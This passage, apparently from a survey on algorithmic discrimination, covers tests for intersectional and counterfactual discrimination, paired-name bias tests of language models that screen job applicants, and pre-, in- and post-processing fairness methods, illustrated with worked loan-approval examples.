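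A comparison of multiple and intersectional discrimination used survey data on 21,790 US law school applicants and an invented admission rule based on grades and test scores. With *k* = 15, the test for multiple discrimination identified 8 non-white women, and the test for intersectional discrimination identified 130, including the same 8. A court that required separate proof on both grounds would therefore miss 122 of the 130 cases.

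Race alone explains most of the difference. For the women who met only the intersectional test, the average refusal rates in each comparison were:

| Protected attribute tested | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Race and sex combined | 93% | 1% |

These women generally failed to show multiple discrimination because the gap by sex was so small. A claim based on race alone would have rested on a 70-point gap, and Alvarez and Ruggieri note that lawyers advise clients to rely on the stronger ground for this reason. The result is a good argument against requiring proof on each ground, but it isn't much evidence of a harm that appears only when race and sex combine, as in Kearns and colleagues' example.

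In the Italian study, Romei and colleagues found some disadvantage for women and a smaller one for researchers from southern Italy, but women from the south fared no worse than women in general.

### The need for an agreed causal model

Every counterpart in these tests depends on the equations. If the people involved in the loan case thought that discrimination explained only half of the estimated effect of the woman's sex on her salary, her counterpart would earn $42,898 instead of $50,796, and the test would compare her with poorer men. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both her sex and her finances, or both her salary and her balance.

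Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the parties and experts to agree on a model, and treat whether it is the ground truth as secondary. This is reasonable for a regulator that consults widely before an investigation. In a lawsuit, however, the bank has a strong incentive to reject a model that makes it look bad, and Alvarez and Ruggieri leave the problem of competing models to future work. They expect the older comparison to remain more popular because it is easier to justify, even though it ignores any effect of sex on salary.

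### Testing a model with invented pairs

When a model makes the decisions, an analyst can test it on invented people instead of searching the records for similar people. Software engineers call this fairness testing. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes a common procedure. A program starts with two records that differ only in the protected attribute. It changes their other attributes at random, submits both to the model, and looks for pairs that receive different decisions. It uses a score to focus the search where more such pairs are likely.

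Some of these programs use only the model's outputs, which is called black-box testing. Others, such as *FairLint-DL* (2026), also use its internal calculations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a tool that links two copies of a neural network. The copies receive the same non-protected attributes but different protected ones, and the tool searches for inputs for which their outputs differ.

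If a model always gives the same output for the same input, finding two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions proves that the attribute changed a decision. Comparing a person with similar people can't prove this. But searching for such pairs doesn't measure how common they are. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that these tests typically report that discriminatory pairs exist, without measuring whether the gap between groups is significant.

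Changing only the protected attribute also reveals nothing about a model that doesn't use it. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, therefore also change attributes that depend on it. One of their examples is a small hiring program that uses only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank number is better. It hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. They assume that belonging to a certain ethnic group worsens a person's college rank by five places.

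An applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th scores −3, and the program hires them. The same applicant from the disadvantaged group would have attended a college ranked 21st and scored −8, and the program would reject them. Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs and found different decisions in 2,250 of them, or 7.5%. If they had changed only ethnicity, they would have found no different decisions. In a real case, someone would have to justify the five-place difference in college rank, as they would the equations in counterfactual situation testing.

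A decision tree trained to describe where the pairs disagreed produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the discriminatory pairs. A developer can use these rules to identify applicants at risk of discrimination, then have the program send their cases to a person or change its decision. In tests on neural networks, this reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%.

### Language models that screen job applicants

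Researchers now run paired tests on language models, which some employers use to screen applications. The legal stakes are growing. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company that sells AI screening software, must face claims of discrimination against black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real job postings. For each posting, they created pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. They asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 of them and only the black applicant in 443, a net gap of 2.1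 percentage points. A similar experiment with human recruiters at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favored black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap between black and white names. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from before 2024, so the evidence for a general change is weak.

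A small net gap can hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B had a net gap of 3.0 points, but the name determined who got the interview in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names and have little to do with race.

Results also depend on the task researchers give the models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, whether the prompt assigned it the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. DeepSeek models favored women in the interview test but men in the salary test, though the two studies may have used different versions.

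However, Keita and colleagues changed more than the name, title and pronouns. They also described the women with words such as "understanding" and the men with words such as "technical". When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Part of the original gap therefore came from the wording. Such wording may matter in real hiring, because people often describe men and women differently, but when a test changes both the wording and the name, we can't attribute the whole gap to sex.

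The amount of detail in the prompt also affects the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favor of black and female candidates, even though the prompt warned against bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of the 36 comparisons they had specified in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking a model to rank applicants rather than rate them made about as much difference as the applicants' demographic group. An employer can't rely on a published result for the same model, and needs to test the model with its own prompt, kind of résumé and type of decision.

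## Prevention in classification

Most research on prevention deals with models that give yes-or-no answers, as Caton and Haas (2020) note in their survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Many of the decisions that discrimination law covers have two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. Two outcomes also keep the mathematics simple. With two groups, each fairness criterion compares only a few percentages, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues concentrate on this case because it shows the definitions most clearly. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, much of the early research examined whether educational and employment tests were fair, and so dealt with numeric scores instead.

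A developer can intervene before, during or after training:

| | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The training data | The learning algorithm | The finished model's outputs |
| What the developer needs | The training data | The training data and control over training | The outputs and some records of true outcomes or groups |
| Does the model need a new applicant's protected attribute? | No | Depends on the method | Usually |
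| Main weakness | Fair data don't guarantee a fair model | Many methods work with only one kind of model | People with the same score can get different decisions |

### Changing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing, which leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others during training. The weight of a record depends on the person's group *s* and the decision *c*:

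W(s, c) = P(s) · P(c) / P(s, c).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and decision if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually do. In the loan table, half of the 200 applicants are women and the bank approved 47.5% of applicants, so we would expect 47.5 approved women if approval were independent of sex. The bank approved only 30 women, so each of them gets a weight of 47.5 / 30 = 1.58.

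| Group and decision | Applicants | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved women | 30 | 47.5 | 1.58 |
| Refused women | 70 | 52.5 | 0.75 |
| Approved men | 65 | 47.5 | 0.73 |
| Refused men | 35 | 52.5 | 1.50 |

Multiplying each count by its weight gives the expected count, so the weighted approval rate is 47.5% for both sexes. Some learning algorithms can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the four groups reach their expected sizes. Their preferential sampling method duplicates or drops borderline cases first, since they think discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcome in those cases.

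Their other main method, which they call massaging, changes the recorded decisions. It turns some women's refusals into approvals and the same number of men's approvals into refusals, which keeps the total number of approvals constant. The number of changes needed on each side is

M = gap · (number of women) · (number of men) / (number of applicants).

For the loan table this is 0.35 · 100 · 100 / 200 = 17.5, which the method rounds up to 18. It therefore changes 36 labels, which brings the approval rates to 48% for women and 47% for men.

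To choose the records, a program first estimates everyone's chance of approval. It then promotes the refused women with the highest estimates and demotes the approved men with the lowest. In the loan table only income can distinguish applicants of the same sex. The method would therefore promote all ten refused higher-income women and eight lower-income women, and demote all five approved lower-income men and 13 higher-income men. The approval rates in the training data would become:

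| | Original | After reweighing | After changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income men | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Higher-income women | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| Lower-income men | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Lower-income women | 25% | 41% | 35% |

Both methods remove the whole gap of 35 points, including the part that income explains, so women now have higher approval rates than men with the same income. Žliobaitė and colleagues, who proposed the formula for the explained difference, avoid this by treating each income level separately. At the higher level they would bring both sexes to 62.5% by changing ten men's approvals and two or three women's refusals. They would leave the lower level unchanged because men and women there already have equal rates. The explained difference of 22.5 points would remain.

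Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on US census records, with high income as the favorable outcome. They altered only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records. An ordinary decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, predicted high income for men at a rate 16.5 percentage points higher than for women. Preferential sampling reduced this gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a nearest-neighbor classifier, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1.

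A developer can also target the rules found in discovery. A 2013 method by Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, described by Hajian and colleagues, changes records until no rule exceeds the chosen threshold of extended lift. It changes either the recorded sex or the recorded decision of some approved men. In the loan table, the rule for refusing higher-income women has a lift of 1.67. To bring this below 1.5, the program could relabel three approved higher-income men as women, or change four of those men's approvals to refusals. Either change lowers the lift without reversing any woman's refusal, so a developer who uses this method should also check what happened to women's approval rates.

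### Changing the learning algorithm

An algorithm can widen a gap that is already in the data, as the income-only model did when it widened a gap of 35 points to 60. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to intervene during training. Ordinary training minimizes the number or size of a model's errors. A developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity being minimized, or limit how unfair the model may be.

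The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues uses a penalty. It modifies logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted attributes and converts the total into a probability. The algorithm chooses the coefficients Θ that minimize

−log-likelihood + η · PI + (λ/2) · ‖Θ‖².

The first term is large when the model's probabilities fit the recorded outcomes badly. The last one discourages extreme coefficients, which often reflect quirks of the training data. PI, the prejudice index, measures how much the predictions depend on the protected attribute:

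PI = Σ P(ŷ, s) · ln [P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) · P(s))],

where the sum covers every combination of prediction and group. This is the quantity that information theorists call mutual information, and it is zero when prediction and group are independent. The fraction inside the logarithm is one divided by the reweighing weight, so the two methods measure the same imbalance. Reweighing removes it from the data, and the penalty discourages it in the model.

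If we treat the bank's own decisions as predictions, the index is 0.063. Holistic AI's software documentation page *Prejudice Remover Regularizer* divides the index by √(H(Y) · H(S)) to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where H(Y) and H(S) measure how unpredictable the outcome and the group are. On that scale the bank scores 0.09. This looks small for a gap of 35 points, so reading the index like a percentage would be misleading.

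The developer sets η, the weight of the penalty on dependence. At zero the penalty disappears, and higher values reduce dependence but worsen the fit somewhat. AIF360, a library of fairness software, uses η = 1 by default. Because η doesn't set a limit on the gap, the developer has to try several values and measure the result of each.

A penalty on probabilities can also leave a gap in decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a 60% chance of repaying a loan, half the women 100%, and the other half 20%. The average is 60% for both men and women, but if the bank approves everyone above 50%, it approves all the men and only half the women. The developer has to check the final decisions too. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues build on the prejudice remover to handle more than two outcomes and combinations of protected attributes.

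Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use limits instead. For statistical parity, their problem is to

minimize err(Q) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group s.

Here err(Q) is the error rate of the classifier Q, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. To solve the problem, they combine the error and the limits in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

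L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c).

In this expression, μ(Q) lists the approval rates, M turns them into differences, and c contains the limits. Each λ sets the penalty for exceeding one limit. The program works as a game between two players. One chooses the classifier that minimizes L, and the other raises λ for whichever limit the classifier exceeds.

Suppose the first classifier trained on the loan table approves too many men. The program might then add 0.2 to the penalty for approving any man and subtract 0.2 from the penalty for approving any woman, where an ordinary error has a penalty of 1. This is equivalent to training on weighted records, with a weight of 1.2 for approved women and refused men and 0.8 for refused women and approved men. Reweighing shifts the weights in the same directions but fixes them before training, whereas this program trains a classifier, checks its approval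 rates, adjusts the weights and trains again.

The method works with many kinds of model because the learning algorithm needs no changes, as long as it accepts weights. The method can also enforce equalized odds by placing limits on approval rates among people with the same true outcome, but it can't enforce criteria such as equal repayment rates among approved applicants, because who is approved depends on the classifier.

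Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, the result comes close to the lowest possible error under the limits. The guarantee is weakest for small groups because, for most kinds of classifier, the uncertainty about a group's approval rate shrinks with the square root of the group's size. For example, four times as many women in the training data would roughly halve the uncertainty about women's approval rate.

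The final classifier is a random mixture of the ones trained along the way. For each applicant, the program draws one of them and uses its decision, so two identical applicants may get different answers. If a developer finds this unacceptable and there are only two groups, the program can instead try a range of penalties for unfairness and keep the best single classifier. With four groups, this search requires too much computation.

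### Changing the outputs

Many models produce a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the score unchanged and choose a separate cutoff for each group. This can achieve either statistical parity or what they call equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

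Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and one cutoff per group usually can't achieve both. Hardt and colleagues therefore add randomness. Suppose a model approves 80% of the men who would repay and 20% of the men who would default, but is less accurate for women, with rates of 70% and 30%. The lender can match the rates by overturning one in six of the model's decisions about men, chosen at random. The true positive rate for men becomes

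80% · 5/6 + 20% · 1/6 = 70%,

and the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 30%. No woman's decision changes. The criterion is met by making the model worse for men, and the only way to do better is to improve its predictions for women. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because the lender now pays for poor predictions about a minority and can reduce the cost by collecting better data.

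They also prove that if the score is the most accurate prediction anyone could make from the applicant's attributes and group, no other training method can produce a classifier that satisfies equalized odds and is better than the one this simple repair produces. If the score is nearly that accurate, the repaired classifier is nearly the best, but the proof gives no such guarantee for a poor score.

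Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months, and imagined a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They then calculated the lender's profit under each rule, as a share of what it would earn with the most profitable cutoff for each racial group:

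| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score cutoff for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that difference but costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much because the lender can predict default no better for any group than for the group whose scores are least informative. These percentages depend on the hypothetical lender's costs and on counting default on any account rather than on the new loan.

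The legal objection is that the lender must use each applicant's race or sex in the decision, which is direct discrimination in the ordinary sense. Kamiran and Calders reject such methods for this reason. They call it contradictory to use the attribute in decisions that should not depend on it, and point out that a company may have to defend those decisions in court. They cite a 2011 ruling of the European Court of Justice that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though accident records showed a real difference in risk.

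Hardt and colleagues reply that the adjustment can compensate for a flaw in the score, but they also show that error rates alone aren't enough to tell whether it does. In one of their invented cases, the score draws on something like the language spoken at home, which predicts the outcome only because it indicates race. Adjusting the score removes this racial profiling. In the other case, the score reflects only wealth, which directly affects repayment, so the adjustment introduces race into the decision. Both cases produce identical statistics for race, score and outcome, so a court would have to look at what the score measures to distinguish them.

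Methods that use sex only during training avoid the most obvious form of this objection. But a developer sometimes needs to use sex at decision time too, as in the loan model based on income alone. With more inputs, a model trained to equalize approval rates may learn to favor applicants with characteristics that are common among women, which is a less visible way of taking sex into account. Caton and Haas warn that changing either the data or the outputs may have legal implications.

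### How the methods compare

Agarwal and colleagues compared methods from all three stages on four datasets: US census incomes, reoffending among defendants with COMPAS scores, bar exam results, and occupations in the Dutch census. They trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest, using logistic regression and a method that combines many decision trees. Their own approach matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Changing labels often gave results that another method could beat on both fairness and accuracy. Reweighing was efficient but frequently left a substantial gap between groups. Separate cutoffs brought the gap close to zero, but sometimes produced more errors than Agarwal and colleagues' method did at a similar gap.

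All the models in this comparison could use the protected attribute when making decisions. Agarwal and colleagues allowed this because separate cutoffs require it and they wanted to give every method the same information. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well their approach works without the attribute, although they list not needing it as an advantage.

A larger comparison by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), supports post-processing. Cruz and Hardt trained thousands of models on several datasets and measured how accurate each method could be at each level of fairness, as defined by equalized odds. No other method they could test did better than taking the most accurate model and adjusting its cutoffs. They argue that earlier studies made two mistakes. Some compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method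 could look better just because its underlying model was better. Others compared a method that removed the gap in error rates between groups completely with one that removed only part of it, which reduces accuracy less.

This is strong evidence for starting with the simplest repair, and it is consistent with the earlier proof about accurate scores. It doesn't establish where a lender should start if it is not allowed to use race or sex in its decisions, because the method that performed best depends on them.

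*FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) searches for good combinations of fairness and accuracy. It trains random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with different settings. It also reverses the protected attribute in 10% to 100% of the training records, so that, for example, some men appear as women and vice versa. After many rounds, it keeps the forests that no other forest beats on both accuracy and statistical parity, and the developer chooses among them.

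d'Alosio and Moussa tested FairRF against 26 alternatives, including ordinary classifiers, variations of FairRF and existing fairness methods. They used 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five measures of predictive quality and three of fairness. FairRF made predictions significantly fairer than ordinary classifiers did while keeping their quality about the same. It also improved all the fairness measures more consistently than existing methods, even though the search used only statistical parity.

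FairRF tunes the forest while optimizing for fairness, so some of its advantage over other methods could come from a better underlying model, which is the first problem Cruz and Hardt describe. The reversed records also raise the legal objection again. d'Alosio and Moussa leave the attribute unchanged in the test data. A forest trained on records in which most women appear as men can apply the bank's old preference for men to actual women, and so use sex to offset the effect of other attributes.

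### A failure on government data

Researchers usually test these methods on a few familiar datasets. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on data from Bristol City Council in England, and most of the attempts failed. The models predicted crimes per 1,000 people in each ward, a small voting district. This is regression, not classification, but the four methods are closely related to the pre-processing methods above.

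Four kinds of model predicted crime well overall. A random forest trained on data from 2016 to 2021 was off by an average of 3.5 crimes per 1,000 people in 2022. But the errors were generally larger in wards with a low share of white residents or a high share of an ethnic minority. For the random forest, the average error in wards with a high share of Chinese residents differed from the average elsewhere by 14.5 crimes per 1,000 people.

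Bo and colleagues then tried four ways to reduce such differences: copying records from the smaller group of wards, creating artificial records by blending real ones, adding random noise to records, and changing the records' weights. They reported results for the population shares of Chinese, Middle Eastern, Christian and Buddhist residents. They also split the data in two ways, holding out either the final year or a random fifth of all records for testing. They reported 128 results in total and called a method effective if it reduced the difference in errors by more than 25%.

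Only nine of the 128 results met that standard, three when the final year was used as the test set and six when the data were split randomly. Several more came close, so the results would look somewhat better under a lower standard. But some attempts widened the differences between groups. In one neural network, adding noise nearly tripled the difference for Buddhist residents, from 3.6 to 10.5.

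Bo and colleagues blame the data, for three main reasons:

- **Change over time.** More than half of the attributes, 58%, shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed who qualified for free school meals in 2018, and crime fell during the pandemic lockdowns. Methods that rebalance old records assume that new ones will resemble them.
- **Old inequalities.** Other attributes, such as information about pupils and jobs, reflect race and religion. When Bo and colleagues removed race and religion from one model's inputs, the difference in errors for Chinese residents stayed at about 13.5.
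- **Late data.** Figures on race and religion come from a census that takes place every ten years, so they can be badly out of date.

Change over time can't be the main explanation. A random division mixes all the years, which largely removes the problem, yet 58 of the 64 attempts still failed. How the study defined its groups may matter more. It set the boundary between "low" and "high" halfway between the smallest and largest shares in any ward. If a few wards have unusually many Chinese residents, they may make up the entire high group, and copying their records adds no information about why crime there is hard to predict.

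All four methods also change or reweight training records. None limits the difference in errors during training, as Agarwal and colleagues' approach could, and none adjusts the finished predictions. The study is good evidence that rebalancing the data can fail even when the models are accurate, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that intervene during or after training, and it covers only one city.

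### The cost in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders worked out what parity must cost when a model already agrees with every recorded decision. Any change then creates an error, and the cheapest way to close the gap is to change decisions in the smaller group. The loss of accuracy is

(smaller group's share of all people) · (reduction in the gap).

In the loan table, the loss of accuracy is 0.5 · 35 = 17.5 points, which corresponds to approving 35 more women. If only 20 of the 200 applicants were women, with the same approval rates, changing seven decisions would be enough and the loss would be 3.5 points. A small loss of overall accuracy may therefore mean only that the protected group is small.

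Changing a model's decisions to reduce a gap between groups lowers accuracy less if the model makes mistakes, because some changes happen to correct them. If a developer changes decisions at random within each group, the loss is that of a perfect model multiplied by 2 · accuracy − 1. For the decision tree in the US census experiment, this formula gives a loss of at least 3.1 points for the reduction that preferential sampling achieved, but the actual loss was 1.75 points. Kamiran and Calders expect a smaller loss like this when a developer changes the least certain cases first, since those decisions were nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Later changes lower accuracy more because the remaining cases are clearer, so removing half of a gap usually loses less than half as much accuracy as removing all of it.

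In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that almost every method could reduce or remove the gap with little effect on accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, which had the largest relative increase in errors. In Kamiran and Calders' tests, an ordinary decision tree had a gap of 35 points on the Dutch data, about twice the gap on the US data, so there was much more to remove.

Fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. A model that predicts every outcome correctly satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. It also satisfies statistical parity if the groups have the same base rate. As an imperfect model's predictions improve, enforcing equalized odds sacrifices less accuracy, but enforcing statistical parity still sacrifices accuracy as long as base rates differ.

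The measured loss of accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that corrects unfair refusals is scored as wrong on the records that contain them. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the records are biased. They still measure accuracy against those records, because any alternative would require them to assume which records are wrong, and that would favor methods that make the same assumption. Repayment records avoid this difficulty, at least for people who received loans.

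Finally, developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite work by Laufer and others on the "less discriminatory alternative", the principle that a company should choose the model with the least disparate impact among those that work equally well. Finding that model takes extra computing and a careful search, but using it does not reduce accuracy.

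## Whether fair data produce fair models

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini used discovery to correct decision records and then trained a classifier on the corrected records, which suggests that prevention could be a by-product of discovery. The reasoning is that a model reproduces the patterns in its training data, so if an analyst finds and removes the discrimination in the data, a model trained on it will not discriminate. Developers still hope pre-processing will work this way. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) describes the aim as training models on "data as if collected in a fair world".

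The weak point is the first step. As the income-only models showed, many classifiers don't reproduce the rates in their data.

### The loan table after reweighing

After reweighing, men and women in the loan table have the same weighted approval rate, 47.5%. Suppose the bank then trains a model on income alone. Each cell below gives the number of applicants and, after the arrow, their total weight.

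| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 60 → 43.8 | 5 → 3.7 |
| Approved women | 10 → 15.8 | 20 → 31.7 |
| Refused men | 20 → 30.0 | 15 → 22.5 |
| Refused women | 10 → 7.5 | 60 → 45.0 |
| Weighted approval rate | 59.7 / 97.2 = 61% | 35.3 / 102.8 = 34% |

Before reweighing, the approval rates were 70% for higher-income applicants and 25% for lower-income applicants. Reweighing moved both rates toward the middle, but neither crossed 50%. A classifier that approves whenever approval is more likely than not therefore still accepts every higher-income applicant and nobody else. It approves 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points, although men and women have equal approval rates in the reweighed training data.

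The model would make the same decisions if it could use sex, because the weighted approval rate is above 50% for both sexes at the higher income level and below 50% for both at the lower one. Changing 36 labels instead of reweighing also produces the same classifier, since the approval rates become 67% and 28%, still on opposite sides of 50%. If the model approved people at random at the weighted rates, the gap would be 0.6 · (61 − 34), or about 16 points. So most of the 60-point gap comes from turning rates into yes-or-no decisions, and the rest comes from the difference in men's and women's incomes.

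The argument does work if the model's inputs contain no information about the protected attribute. If the bank had exact incomes, it could count the better-paid half of each sex as "higher income", which would move 30 men down a level and 30 women up. Any rule based on the new levels would approve men and women at the same rate. However, the bank would need to know new applicants' sex to assign their levels in the same way. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, also argue that this approach can sacrifice too much accuracy. They prove that making the data independent of the protected attribute is at least as strict as making one model's predictions independent of it.

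### Why the classifier's errors matter

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, worked out how the gap in a classifier's predictions relates to the gap in its training data:

gap in predictions = gap in data + error bias,

error bias = (FP_men − FN_men) − (FP_women − FN_women).

FP_men is the share of all men whom the classifier approves but the data list as refused, and FN_men is the share of all men whom it refuses but the data list as approved. The terms for women are defined the same way. Wrong approvals raise a group's approval rate and wrong refusals lower it, so the error bias measures how much the classifier's mistakes favor men over women overall.

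After the 36 label changes, the data contain 47 approved men and 48 approved women, a gap of −1 point. The classifier approves 80 men, 33 more than in the data, and 20 women, 28 fewer. Its error bias is therefore 33 + 28 = 61 points, and adding this to the gap in the data gives a gap of 60 points in its decisions. Neither clean data nor balanced errors are enough alone, because the sum of the data gap and the error bias has to be small.

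This equation covers only the people in the training data. For new people, Zhang and colleagues prove that

P(|gap for new people| ≤ |gap in data + error bias| + t) ≥ 1 − δ(t).

Here t is a margin for sampling error, and δ(t) limits the chance that the margin is too small. If the algorithm chooses among N possible classifiers, and the data contain n people, n_m of them men and n_w women, then

δ(t) = 4N² · exp(−n_m · n_w · t² / n).

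Only four classifiers can be built from two income levels. Even with so few, 95% confidence requires a margin of 38 points with the bank's 200 records, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. With 20,000 records, half of them from men, the margin falls to about four points.

The theorem assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the recorded attributes, that no recorded attribute influences the protected attribute, and that the decision doesn't influence any other attribute. It also counts every effect of the protected attribute as discrimination, including any effect through income. Under these assumptions, the risk difference measures the causal effect of sex on approval. The last assumption is hard to accept for a lender that may legitimately consider income, because all 35 points in the loan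 table would then count as discrimination. The equation for the error bias is arithmetic and holds without these assumptions.

### Changing only the labels

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants this guarantee should modify only the labels (the recorded decisions), so that new applicants will resemble the people in the training data. If the developer changes other attributes, the model may look fair on the altered data but behave differently with real applicants.

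They put reweighing among the methods that change more than labels, presumably because the weights alter the mix of people. In the loan table, 80% of men have higher incomes, but after reweighing these men account for only 74% of the men's total weight. For women, the share with higher incomes rises from 20% to 23%. The classifier's gap between men and women is therefore about 51 points on the weighted data and 60 on the actual applicants.

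Their remedy has two phases. In the first, the developer changes labels until the gap in the data is below a chosen limit. In the second, the developer trains a classifier and adds its error bias to the remaining gap. If the total is over the limit, a program reverses some of the classifier's decisions at random, at a different rate for each group. In the loan example, it could overturn about 41% of the men's approvals and 35% of the women's refusals, which would leave 47 men and 48 women with loans. The second phase is post-processing, so it is open to the usual legal objection that the bank must use each applicant's sex.

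To test the remedy, Zhang and colleagues built a causal model from US census records, in which the share of men with high incomes exceeded the share of women by 13 points. They used it to generate 100 training sets of each size, removed almost the whole gap from each set, and trained decision trees. Their limit was 5 points. The average gaps in predictions for the whole population were:

| Training records | Labels changed | Labels changed, decisions corrected | Other attributes changed, decisions corrected |
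|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| 2,000 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 10.7 |

Clean labels alone roughly halved the original gap but left it above the limit, and collecting more data hardly helped. In the last column, other attributes were changed in the training data but not for new people, so the result doesn't show that changing them must fail. Sohn and colleagues avoid this mismatch by making the same changes to new people's attributes.

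### Several classifiers trained on cleaned data

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, tested five kinds of classifier on four datasets. They first ran a fairness method by Calders and Verwer, which replaced the recorded outcomes with the predictions of an adjusted naive Bayes model. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the new outcomes and measured the gap by sex, in percentage points:

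| Classifier | US census | Canadian census | German credit | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cleaned data) | 0.7 | 3.4 | 14.1 | 9.7 |
| Bayes network | 24.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Decision tree | 14.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Logistic regression | 10.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Neural network | 9.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Support vector machine | 10.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

Only the two census datasets were fair by Liu and colleagues' own limit of 5 points. Every classifier produced a substantial gap on the US data, but none exceeded the limit on the Canadian data. The German data were unfair but produced mostly fair classifiers. However, nobody can recover a person's sex from that file, so those figures are not evidence about sex discrimination.

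The equation for the error bias connects discrimination in a classifier to discrimination in its training data, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the two are independent. A classifier that makes few errors can't discriminate much more or less than its data. The Canadian classifiers disagreed with the cleaned outcomes in only about 4% of cases, and their gaps stayed within about a point of the original. The US results do show that clean data are not enough to make a classifier fair, and that overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. The decision tree had the best average of true positive and true negative rates, but the second-largest gap.

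A company that shares cleaned data with others has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what models they will train. Sohn and colleagues derived a condition under which any such model is sure to be fairer than one trained on the original data. The company trains a reference model of its own, from a class of models broad enough to include the users' models. The reduction in its dependence on the protected attribute must then exceed a sum of several terms. Two of them measure how poorly the reference model and the user's model fit the altered labels, each calculated as

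d = √(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels if both are yes-or-no. With a correlation of 0.9 for both models, these two terms add up to 0.89, and the largest possible reduction is 1. Few real models are likely to meet such a condition. A model can become fairer without meeting it, and Sohn and colleagues report good results with several kinds of model, but users would still have to measure the gap in their own predictions.

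### What a fair model can leave undiscovered

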